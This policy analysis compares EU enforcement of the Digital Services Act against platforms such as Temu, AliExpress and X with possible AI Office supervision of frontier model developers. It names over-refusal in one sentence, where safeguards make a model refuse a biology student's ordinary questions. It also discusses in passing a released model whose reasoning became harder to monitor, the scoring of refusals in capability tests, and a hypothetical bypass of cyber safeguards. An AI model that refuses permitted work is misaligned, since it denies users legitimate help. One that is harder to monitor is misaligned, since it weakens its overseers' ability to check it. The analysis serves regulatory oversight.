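**Comparison between developers.** The AI Office receives unredacted Frameworks from all signatories that have models with systemic risk, so it can compare them in a way that outsiders can't. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities as defined in its Preparedness Framework. If another developer puts a model with similar test results in a lower tier, the AI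 Office should ask that developer to explain the difference.

Comparing developers is less useful when they all have the same weakness, and it can lower standards. In the framework versions that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to consider competitors' practices when judging whether their own safeguards were adequate. Anthropic reasoned that its model would add little risk if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one without equivalent safeguards. If every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others and none has to improve, even though the reasoning may hold for a single release. Measure 4.2 of the Code allows a company to proceed only if the risks from its model are acceptable, with no exception for what competitors do.

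Meta has not signed the Code, but it has published its own framework, which scored highest among those of the 12 companies for describing how a catastrophe could happen. The AI Office can apply the four questions to it. According to Christoph, the Commission has said that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail.

### Making developers' choices visible

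All these sources could still leave out decisions that look like technical details. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that claims about safety depend on dozens of judgement calls that developers don't have to present as judgement calls. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such choices are unavoidable, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Developers could make different choices from one another, but they would have to disclose what they chose at each point and the principles behind it.

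Her first example comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused to do a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious, because it is more likely to exaggerate a danger than to miss one, but it can change a score a lot. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 40. Its score is 80% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures and 67% if the tester leaves them out. If a developer's threshold were 50%, its decision would depend on how it counted refusals, which many readers would overlook.

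She also cites OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard, that is, its tendency to behave as its developer intends. Better measurements could show how much harder monitoring had become, but someone would still have to decide how much harder is acceptable.

Martino Lena's last example is about access. Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test the model Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Martino Lena accepts that the company may have made both decisions in good faith. She objects that the public has to rely on a company's good faith for something a regulator should be able to examine.

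The AI Office can already get some of this information. The Code requires a Model Report to explain how the company scored its tests, which should include how it treated refusals. Signatories must also record their key decisions on risk and supply the record on request. But the AI Office has to know which decisions to ask about, and a company may not regard the treatment of refusals as a key decision. A standard list would solve that problem and show the AI Office which developers made unusual choices.

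Martino Lena deliberately leaves open whether a choice was good enough, because she considers fixed safety standards unrealistic while the technology is changing so fast. Under her proposal, a developer could set an excessively high threshold and still comply fully with the disclosure rule by disclosing it and giving its reasons. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the risk was acceptable under Article 55, but it would at least know which choice it was judging. Martino Lena wants the next revision of the Code to include the list. Until then, the AI Office could start with her three examples, all from public documents, and ask every signatory how it handled the same decisions.

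## Closing a case: commitments, action plans and fines

When the Commission finds fault with a risk assessment, it can close the case by agreement or by a non-compliance decision, and it did both with the marketplace AliExpress. In an agreement, it makes the company's promises legally binding and doesn't rule on whether the company broke the law. In a non-compliance decision, it finds a breach, may impose a fine and then supervises how the company fixes the breach.

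### AliExpress: an agreement and a fine

The Commission opened its case against AliExpress on 14 March 2024. On 18 June 2025 it accepted commitments that settled most of its concerns. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* lists what they covered:

- systems for detecting certain illegal products, such as medicines, food supplements and adult material, including those that traders promote through hidden links;
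- the tools for reporting illegal products and for complaining about AliExpress's decisions;
- the transparency of advertising and recommender systems;
- the traceability of traders;
- researchers' access to public data.

A dedicated team at AliExpress must check that the commitments are working and send regular reports to an independent monitoring trustee. The trustee reports to the Commission once a year. If AliExpress breaks a commitment, the Commission will only have to prove the breach, not that the original conduct was illegal.

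The commitments left open whether AliExpress had properly assessed and mitigated the risk of illegal products. The Commission issued preliminary findings on that question the same day it accepted the commitments, and fined AliExpress €550 million 13 months later, on 20 July 2026.

PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) describes the faults in the assessment. AliExpress had not properly examined whether it employed enough people to review suspicious listings and had overestimated its detection system. It had judged its moderation by a single number that did not properly measure whether illegal products were kept off the site or came back in a similar form. The Commission's tests showed that AliExpress had recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them.

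The Commission also found the safeguards inadequate. Unsafe toys, dangerous cosmetics and counterfeits stayed online for weeks after AliExpress had detected them. Traders put products in the wrong category to get easier checks, and stores remained active after AliExpress had penalised them.

AliExpress published its risk assessment in the first round, in late 2024, so the July decision is the first final ruling on an assessment from that round. A decision on TikTok or Meta would be the first on a social network's assessment.

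DW reported that AliExpress planned to appeal, but in a statement in Fortune the company said only that it was "considering all available options". AliExpress had until 20 October to submit an action plan. If it used all that time, the Commission's decision on the plan is due by about 20 December. No decision was publicly known in early December.

### Which problems suit an agreement

The Commission divided its concerns about Meta in a similar way. On 30 November 2026 it accepted commitments on how users of Facebook and Instagram report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out. On 3 December the Commission issued preliminary findings on Meta's assessment of scam advertisements.

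Commitments work best when they are easy to check. Anyone can test whether a reporting form works or a search tool returns the right advertisements. A promise to assess risks more carefully is much harder to check, and it would not fix a poor past assessment. TikTok's promise to withdraw its Lite rewards programme was the easiest kind to check, because the programme was either available or not.

Closing a case by agreement is not always faster than imposing a fine. The Commission accepted Meta's commitments 13 months after its preliminary findings of October 2025, and it took just as long to fine AliExpress after preliminary findings in that case. Agreements also leave other companies without a ruling on what the law requires.

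Article 93(3) of the AI Act also provides for commitments. If a provider offers them to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it sees no need for further action. Christoph thinks this could be a powerful tool if the Commission uses it early and openly, but he warns that accepting vague assurances would show companies that the Commission wants to avoid confrontation.

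A useful commitment from an AI developer would therefore include something to measure. "We will strengthen our safeguards against cyber misuse" would be almost impossible to enforce. It would be much easier to check a promise to have outside experts attack the safeguards for a set number of hours before each release and to send the AI Office every successful attack. That promise would also cover later models, whereas a promise about one model loses its value when the company replaces that model.

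### How an action plan works

After a non-compliance decision, the company has to repair what it did wrong. Article 75 of the DSA sets out a special procedure for breaches of the extra duties that only very large platforms have, including risk assessment:

1. The Commission sets a deadline for the action plan. Temu and AliExpress each had about three months.
2. The company submits the plan, which must include an independent audit of the promised measures.
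3. The European Board for Digital Services has one month to give an opinion.
4. The Commission has another month to decide whether the plan is good enough and to set a period for carrying it out.
5. If the company does not comply, the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments.

The Commission's decision against X shows the limits of this procedure. X had to submit an action plan for its advertising database and researchers' access to data. Its misleading blue checkmarks breached a duty that also applies to smaller platforms, and for that breach X only had to tell the Commission within 60 working days what it would do, according to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*.

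The Board's opinion does not bind the Commission. In June 2026 the Board judged X's plan insufficient, mainly because of the proposed audit. The Commission accepted the plan a month later after clarifying several points that X must take into account, according to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). The Commission has not published those clarifications in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether they resolve the Board's objection.

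X must carry out the plan within six months, by about mid-January 2027, and then submit the audit. It must fully implement any recommendations from the auditor. This requirement is stricter than the one in the yearly audits, where X was able to reject FTI's recommendations by giving reasons.

The procedure adds a lot of time. The Commission accepted Temu's plan five months after fining the company and almost exactly two years after opening the case. X's deadline for carrying out its plan is more than three years after the Commission opened its case against X.

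### The fines so far

The Commission had imposed three publicly known DSA fines by early December 2026. The table compares them with two cases that ended in commitments.

| Case | Main subject | Outcome | Days from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | Launch without a risk assessment report | Commitments, August 2024 | 105 |
| AliExpress, settled part | Reporting, transparency and tracing of traders | Commitments, June 2025 | 461 |
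| Temu | Risk assessment | €200 million, May 2026 | 574 |
| X | Transparency and access to data | €120 million, December 2025 | 718 |
| AliExpress, contested part | Risk assessment and mitigation | €550 million, July 2026 | 858 |

The fine against X was for faults that outsiders can largely see, not for a poor risk assessment. The case still took almost five months longer than Temu's, so a breach that is easier to observe does not guarantee a quick decision.

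AliExpress received the largest fine partly because of its size. It has nearly 200 million EU users, according to DW, and Temu reported 92 million in 2024. The fines come to roughly €2.80 per user for AliExpress and €2.20 for Temu. The comparison is rough because the Commission has not published a formula and also considers how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. AliExpress had breached the duty to mitigate risk as well as the duty to assess it.

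The fine on AliExpress could have been higher. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) notes that the Commission counted the DSA's novelty in the company's favor. That novelty should carry less weight with each decision, but the first AI developer to face a fine under the AI Act could argue that its law is new too.

A fine can also lead to years in court. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul its fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support it. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission is ready to defend its position (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A case against an American AI developer could meet the same resistance, which gives the Commission another reason to prefer agreements. But if it settles every difficult case, no court will clarify the law.

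### Powers under the two laws

The Commission can impose larger fines under the DSA, but the AI Act gives it more direct control over the product.

| | DSA, for a very large platform | AI Act, for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for a breach | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Maximum fine for incorrect or incomplete information | 1% of turnover | Also 3% or €15 million |
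| Binding commitments | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory action plan | Yes, for breaches of the extra duties | No equivalent procedure |
| Measures before a fine | Interim measures in urgent cases | Orders to comply or to reduce a risk |
| Taking the product off the market | A national court can temporarily restrict access, as a last resort | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

The €15 million figure in the AI Act matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, such as a new company with a powerful model and few customers. Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to supply information or access, but Article 101 of the AI Act applies the 3% maximum to those failures too.

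The power to withdraw a model could matter far more to a developer than the fine, because a withdrawal would stop the model's EU sales. A withdrawal would also disrupt every business that had built a product on the model, so the Commission would need strong evidence before ordering one. It would not work well for a model that anyone can download, because the Commission cannot recall copies people already have.

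### A case can outlast the model

Temu's case took about 19 months from opening to decision, and Temu's risk assessment was a month old when the case began. Temu replied that the decision did not reflect its current systems, an argument that would be much more convincing from an AI developer.

OpenAI's flagship model was Sol when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). OpenAI announced its next major model, Astra, within days and had released it by early December. If it kept replacing its flagship every four or five months, it would release about four more during a case as long as Temu's. One replacement is weak evidence for that pace, but even at one new flagship a year, a case of that length about Sol, opened in September 2026, would end in late March 2028, after OpenAI had replaced the model.

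The documents would also change, and with updates every six months, the AI Office could receive three new versions of a Model Report in 19 months. A case about the Framework would stay relevant for longer, because the same fault can affect each of a company's models. A formal case would therefore often do more good if it targeted the Framework and used one model as evidence.

The AI Office also has few people for such work. Stan reported in July 2026 that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. Even with only the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's chairs expected, that would leave about two to seven people for each provider to read the documents, test models and build legal cases. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

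The AI Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for some AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own models. The rules for cases about models are already in force, but the procedural rules for this new duty were still a draft on 19 November 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) shows.

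### What could happen sooner

Under the DSA, the Commission can impose interim measures before a final decision if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users. The power helps only if companies believe that the Commission will use it. The threat of such measures was enough in the TikTok Lite case, but by early December 2026 the Commission had announced none against X over Grok.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can order a provider to comply with its duties without fining it first. It can also order the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about that risk. If an evaluation took the AI Office about the 20 business days that the Code suggests to developers, the Office could have results within weeks, although getting access and preparing the tests would take extra time.

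Suppose a company claims in its Model Report that its safeguards against cyberattacks are robust, but the AI Office's experts bypass them in an afternoon. The Commission could order the company to limit the model's most dangerous functions to customers it has vetted until the safeguards pass a new test. This would be less drastic than withdrawing the model and faster than a fine, which might come only after the model's successor is released. The company would keep most of its sales and have a strong reason to fix the problem quickly.

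A structured dialogue before any order could be faster still. The AI Office should set an end date for it, because otherwise a company that expects to replace a model in a few months can keep talking until the question no longer matters.

The Commission can also publish preliminary findings. These do not oblige a company to change anything, but in Temu's case they came after 270 days, less than half the time it took to reach the fine. Christoph believes that platforms took the DSA more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing findings. That is plausible, but he gives no measurements of how their behaviour changed.

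### Whether fines make documents vaguer

Fines can also affect what companies write. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) argues that the DSA's duties on risk "rely on self-incrimination". A platform must explain why its service is dangerous and what it is doing about that, then wait for the Commission to decide whether it has done enough. The firm mainly complains about uncertainty, but its argument also implies that a cautious lawyer would advise a platform to admit as little as possible.

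The Commission uses these reports as evidence. Its decision against AliExpress drew on the company's assessments from 2023 and 2024. Its preliminary findings against Meta go further by citing Meta's own reports to show that the company had identified the risk of scam advertisements and failed to learn from experience. The Commission could not have made that argument if Meta had never mentioned the risk.

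However, writing less did not protect Temu, which was fined for a vague risk assessment. Jahangir reported that EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the assessment "lacks specificity" and was not based on solid evidence. A company that leaves out a known risk also takes a chance, because the Commission can demand internal documents and fine the company for an incomplete answer.

AliExpress is a more awkward example for both sides. Its assessment did include a number, but the Commission criticised the company for choosing a poor one. A company could conclude that it needs better measurements, as Lewis Silkin does, or that any number gives the Commission something to attack. But the Commission criticised AliExpress for relying on this one indicator, so leaving it out would have made the assessment even weaker.

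None of these cases involved a company that described a serious risk accurately and then dealt with it well. Meta allegedly named a risk but did too little about it. The cases therefore give companies good reason to act on the risks they admit. They don't yet show that a company can safely be honest about a difficult problem when its safeguards only partly work, as will often be the case for AI developers.

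The Grok case could settle part of the argument, because X left Grok out of its yearly reports, as Vergnolle found. If the Commission fines X for that omission, companies will know they can be fined for leaving out a risky feature. If it closes the case without consequences, or punishes X only for the harmful images, companies will think it safer to leave a risky feature out than to report it.

To answer the wider question, researchers would need to compare reports from before and after the fines. They could count the figures specific to each service, the weaknesses companies admit and the risks companies rate as high. The marketplaces' 2027 reports would be a better test than their 2026 ones, because many companies had nearly finished their 2026 assessments when the Commission fined AliExpress in July. Social networks could be a comparison group, at least until the Commission fines one of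 them for a poor assessment.

If the reports contain more figures and admit at least as many weaknesses, that would suggest that fines improve them. If they contain fewer of both, that would support the lawyers' warning. Companies could also add flattering statistics but leave out their doubts, and anyone who counted only the figures would wrongly conclude that the reports had improved.

Readers can't tell from the public reports whether a company knows more than it writes. The Commission could find out by requesting the internal analysis behind a sample of reports and checking which risks the companies left out of the final versions. The AI Office could do the same with Frameworks, starting with each Framework's change log. If a developer replaced a measurable threshold with a general promise soon after another company was fined, the developer's internal discussion of the change would be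 the best evidence of its reasons.

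## Differences between the two laws that limit the comparison

The Commission fined Temu and AliExpress over their risk assessments under Article 34 of the DSA, and the AI Act has no closely equivalent article. An AI developer in a similar case could argue that the AI Act covers different risks, results in different documents and leaves the details to a voluntary code. The stronger those arguments are, the less the precedent applies.

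### Two versions of systemic risk

The DSA lists areas of harm without defining "systemic risk", while the AI Act ties the term to a model's high-impact capabilities. CMPF, a research centre on media freedom at the European University Institute, considers that the two concepts only partly overlap. It describes the DSA's version as a tool for questioning how a platform works, including its effects on public debate and media diversity. In its view, the AI Act's version is more technical, applies "upstream" to the developer, and has little connection to what happens once content spreads.

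Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, finds the two laws' concepts of systemic risk much more similar than they appear. The AI Act's list of protected interests seems closed and the DSA's open, but the AI Act's ends with "society as a whole", which could include almost anything. The DSA refers to risks in the EU and the AI Act to effects on the EU market, but Palumbo expects this to make little practical difference because lawmakers adopted both laws under the EU's power to remove obstacles to its internal market.

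He does accept one significant difference. A platform's risk comes from its reach, while a model's capabilities can create a systemic risk even if the model has few customers.

Palumbo is probably right that many of the same harms fall under both laws, but the difference between reach and capabilities matters a lot to a reviewer. Harm on a platform often builds up from many small exposures, so the Commission could criticise Temu for underestimating how often shoppers encountered illegal products. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might answer millions of harmless questions for every dangerous one. Its reviewer needs to know what the most dangerous user could do with it, and can learn little about that from average use.

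The Commission's other two objections, that Temu relied on general facts and neglected design, apply more easily to AI safety frameworks because they do not depend on the kind of risk.

Neither law makes clear when a harm becomes systemic. Palumbo distinguishes risks that come from a system, such as a platform, from risks to a system on which society depends, such as the flow of information before an election. He thinks the two laws cover both kinds, but finds no accepted theory of how digital services damage something as diffuse as civic discourse. A social network can therefore dispute whether any harm occurred. An AI developer could hardly dispute the harm of a biological attack, so the argument would be about how likely an attack is and how much the model would contribute to it.

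Developers also have less control than platforms over where the harm occurs. Another business may build a product on a model or retrain it. The European Commission (2025) explained in its July guidelines that if a company modifies a model with systemic risk enough to become the provider of the modified version, it takes on the same duties for that version. Providers keep these duties even if they release the model as open source.

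If a model causes harm in another company's product, its developer might try to blame that company. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk makes that harder, because it expressly covers risks that spread through the value chain. But the other company may hold the best evidence of the harm, whereas Temu had the records of its own marketplace.

### Models inside very large platforms

Recital 118 of the AI Act covers products that fall under both laws. A company that embeds a model in a very large platform and meets the DSA's duties on systemic risk is presumed to have met the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Palumbo treats this as further evidence that the two laws' concepts of systemic risk are similar.

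The presumption could soon matter for ChatGPT. OpenAI might argue that a good DSA assessment of the service also covers the model behind it, since the DSA's list of risks includes public security and public health. That argument should not succeed, because the assessment will be about ChatGPT as a search engine in the EU. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other businesses, and someone who stole a model could use it without ChatGPT.

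The AI Office can therefore reasonably treat theft, loss of control and uses outside ChatGPT as risks that the DSA does not cover. Harmful manipulation is harder to classify, because it can happen within the chatbot and affect elections, and the DSA covers effects on elections.

### Findings about a service and promises about models

A platform's risk assessment report contains findings about a service that people already use, while a Framework contains rules that a developer promises to apply to its models, including ones it has not built yet. The Commission could check Temu's findings by buying chargers on Temu, but a rule about future models has no results to check.

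The Model Report is closer than the Framework to a platform's risk assessment because it contains findings about a particular model. A reviewer can ask, as in Temu's case, whether the conclusion was reasonable given the evidence the company had or could have obtained. A case about a Model Report would also be easier to base on Article 55, which requires a provider to evaluate its model and to assess and mitigate the risks, but does not mention a Framework.

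The first assessments come at different stages, however. Temu had been selling to EU consumers for almost a year and a half when it submitted its first one. A developer writes its first Model Report before the public has used the model, so it must rely mainly on its own tests and those of outside evaluators. The six-monthly updates are more like a platform's yearly reports, because by then the developer should know how people use the model and how often its safeguards fail.

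A mistake in a Model Report can also have more immediate consequences than one in a platform's risk assessment, because the developer uses the report to justify a release. If the AI Office finds a serious mistake a year later, it may be too late to prevent harm.

The DSA document most like a Framework is the action plan that a platform submits after a breach. Like a Framework, Temu's plan was a set of promises about how the company would assess risk, such as by using "reliable metrics". The Commission had to decide whether those promises were good enough before it could see the results, as the AI Office must do with a Framework. But by early December 2026, Temu's was the only accepted plan about risk assessment, and the Commission had published only the plan's main points.

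A reviewer can judge some of a Framework's promises in advance. METR's example framework has sections on monitoring after release, independent external assessors, and the contents and updates of Model Reports. If a developer's Framework has no procedure for updating a Model Report, the AI Office can object without waiting for a model to cause harm.

### What signing the Code proves

A very large platform that does no risk assessment breaks the DSA itself. The legal position is less direct for an AI developer, because the detailed requirements are in the Code. The European Commission says in its questions and answers that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet those they already have under the AI Act.

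Under its guidelines, the European Commission will focus on checking whether a signatory follows the Code, and may reduce a fine in light of the commitments the company has carried out. But the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies develop at the Commission's request, would give companies stronger protection than the Code. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The Code is a substitute until such standards are available.

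| Developer's position | What it can rely on |
|---|---|
| Follows a harmonised standard, once one is available | A legal presumption that it complies |
| Signs and follows the Code | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, without that presumption |
| Signs only some chapters | The same benefit, but only for those chapters |
| Does not sign | Its own evidence that its measures satisfy the Act |

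Departing from the Code is not in itself a breach of the AI Act. To fine a signatory, the Commission would have to show that the company failed to meet a duty in the Act. That is easiest where the Code and the Act require the same thing. For example, a signatory that did no adversarial testing would breach Article 55 of the Act even if the Code did not require testing.

Judging a developer's risk assessment is harder where the Code adds detail. A developer that included three random samples from a test in its Model Report, instead of the required five, would have departed from the Code but might still have assessed the risk well.

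Even so, a signatory could not easily dismiss a departure from the Code as unimportant. It chose the Code as its way of complying with the Act, so it would have to explain what it did instead. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper from interface, describes the Code as more or less a compliance manual that also shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act.

The Commission also gave signatories until August 2026 to adapt. If a signatory had not fully carried out every commitment straight after signing, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith during that period and not accuse it of violating the Act. Temu had no such protection, and the Commission fined it over its first assessment. A case against a signatory would therefore be stronger if it relied on what the company did after 2 August 2026.

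According to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI because of "legal uncertainties" and measures that it said went far beyond the AI Act. If a measure does go beyond the Act, the Commission cannot fine Meta merely for omitting it.

But Meta can't ignore the Code completely. The Commission expects a company that doesn't follow the Code to report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance in a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. Such a company may also face more requests for access to its models. This gives some support to Meta's complaint, since the Code serves as a benchmark even for a company that rejected it. Meta can still choose different measures if it can justify them.

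The DSA has voluntary codes too. According to *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, a code on disinformation became the first official DSA code of conduct in February 2025. That code covers only one kind of risk, while the safety chapter of the AI Code covers the whole process of assessing and managing systemic risk. The fines on Temu and AliExpress were for breaches of the DSA itself, so we can infer little from them about how the Commission will treat a company that signs a code and then departs from it.

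### Free expression and dangerous capabilities

The DSA's critics worry that the Commission could use vaguely defined risks to influence what people may write online. Eder, a legal scholar, argues that the Commission should not set substantive standards for content moderation, such as which lawful posts a platform should make less visible. Public debate helps decide elections, so a public authority should not be able to steer it.

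Eder contrasts content moderation with carbon dioxide emissions. A government can measure how much a company emits, establish the effects scientifically and set a limit, but there is no similarly objective way to measure harm to public debate.

He therefore wants the Commission to focus on procedure, through a yearly process he calls a "virtuous loop". Platforms would work with civil society groups to assess risks and choose mitigation measures. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services would check whether the platforms had taken the groups' views into account, and the platforms would improve the next assessment. The groups would help define the substantive standards, and the Commission would use its powers to make companies respond to them.

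Eder also warned that without such a requirement, the DSA could reduce civil society's influence, because company lawyers would see consultation as a legal risk and advise against any that regulators did not demand. Campaign groups found little sign of consultation in the first reports, which is consistent with this warning, but the reports do not give the companies' reasons.

He acknowledges that his solution has weaknesses, because civil society groups often disagree and well-funded groups can have more influence than poor or marginalised ones. He suggests that social media councils, independent bodies that advise on content moderation, could make participation fairer and turn conflicting views into practical proposals, but someone would still have to choose between those proposals.

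Calvet-Bademunt and Barata extend the concern about free expression to the AI Act, which they fear officials could use to suppress particular views. They consider the phrase "society as a whole" particularly vague and worry that a political institution enforces the rules. They cite a Politico report that Thierry Breton, the commissioner then responsible for the DSA, wanted investigations into X's handling of the Israel-Hamas conflict. The Commission opened such investigations within weeks.

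The Commission needs more restraint for some risks than for others. Limiting how much a model may help someone make nerve gas does not favour any political opinion, and neither does a rule on protecting a model from theft. The case against government standards is therefore much weaker for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Office could reasonably tell a developer that its threshold for one of these risks is too high.

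Eder's point about measurement still applies, because testers can score a model on biology tasks but can't calculate from the score how likely an attack is. A numerical limit might therefore look more scientific than it is. The AI Office would have to revise such a limit as evidence improved, but uncertainty is not a good reason to leave the choice entirely to the developer.

Harmful manipulation is closer to the problem Eder worries about. To set a standard for it, the AI Office would have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. A standard for how a chatbot discusses a war or an election could pressure developers to favour the government's view. For this risk, the AI Office should mostly assess the developer's procedure, asking whether it tested for manipulation, consulted people with different political views and explained its choices.

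Safeguards against weapons can also restrict lawful speech, for instance if a model refuses to answer a biology student's ordinary questions. The AI Office could ask how often this happens.

Lawmakers can set substantive rules for some harms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Omnibus bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. With a ban, elected lawmakers decide what is unacceptable, and an authority can act against the system without first judging a company's risk assessment, which the Commission must do in the Grok case.

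### Who defines the problem

A more basic objection to both laws is that they let companies decide what the problem is. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* makes this argument about platforms, which have wide freedom under Article 34 to decide which risks matter and how to measure them. Regulators and researchers also depend heavily on the platforms' data. Presenting a political dispute as a technical "risk" also favours small adjustments over larger reforms. A social network might add a reminder to take a break, but it is unlikely to give up a business model that depends on keeping people's attention. The criticism fits Meta well, because it built its assessment of Facebook mainly around its existing rules.

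Palumbo also raises, but does not answer, the constitutional question of whether lawmakers can leave political choices to companies. He calls the companies' role "quasi-regulatory" because they may have to decide, for instance, whether to restrict lawful posts to protect an election. In the *Meroni* judgment of the 1950s, the EU's Court of Justice limited the powers that EU institutions can delegate to other bodies. A ruling against leaving such choices to companies could affect the AI Act as well as the DSA.

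The best defence of the approach is that companies know their own products. Regulators would struggle to write detailed rules for hundreds of features that change every few months, and the rules might soon be useless. A company's engineers can find weaknesses that no outsider would think of.

The threat of fines and criticism also gives the company a reason to use that knowledge. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* uses the scholar Michael Power's term "secondary risk" for the danger an organisation faces if others judge its risk management inadequate. A danger to the public becomes a business problem too if the platform may be fined for neglecting it. Campaigners, researchers and journalists can increase the pressure by challenging the company's view of the risk.

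The AliExpress case partly supports both sides. The company chose a poor measure of its own moderation, but the Commission rejected the measure and imposed a fine. However, the case took more than two years, and regulators can't investigate every doubtful number companies report.

The criticism is weaker for AI in one respect. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, with more than 1,400 participants and 1,600 written submissions. Every company that signs the safety chapter must consider the same four risks, so a company with no policy on biological weapons must still consider them. Signatories must also decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, so they could at least decide against release.

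The criticism applies more strongly to how those risks are measured. Developers set their own thresholds, design many of the tests and employ many of the people best qualified to judge the results. The DSA gives independent researchers a way to obtain data from platforms, but the AI Act gives them no comparable right to data from developers.

Companies also help interpret the Code. The European Commission reports that the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could be useful if it stops companies from choosing the easiest reading of each measure. It could also lead the AI Office to accept the industry's view of what is practical, especially if the office rarely hears from anyone else with the same expertise.

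Risks beyond the four compulsory ones are the easiest to neglect. Palumbo mentions unemployment and inequality among the long-term effects that might count as systemic risks. A company that sells its models as a way to cut staff costs has little reason to list job losses as a risk, and its public summary may not show whether it considered them.

The criticism is more serious for AI than for platforms. A compulsory list of risks achieves little if each developer can decide how to measure them and how much danger to accept, and few outsiders can check the developer's work. Palumbo suggests transparency and wider participation as safeguards for both laws. The AI Office could start by publishing the thresholds that developers use for each compulsory risk and inviting comments from independent scientists, security experts and civil society groups. Publishing a threshold would seldom help an attacker,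 although the test questions behind it might have to stay secret.
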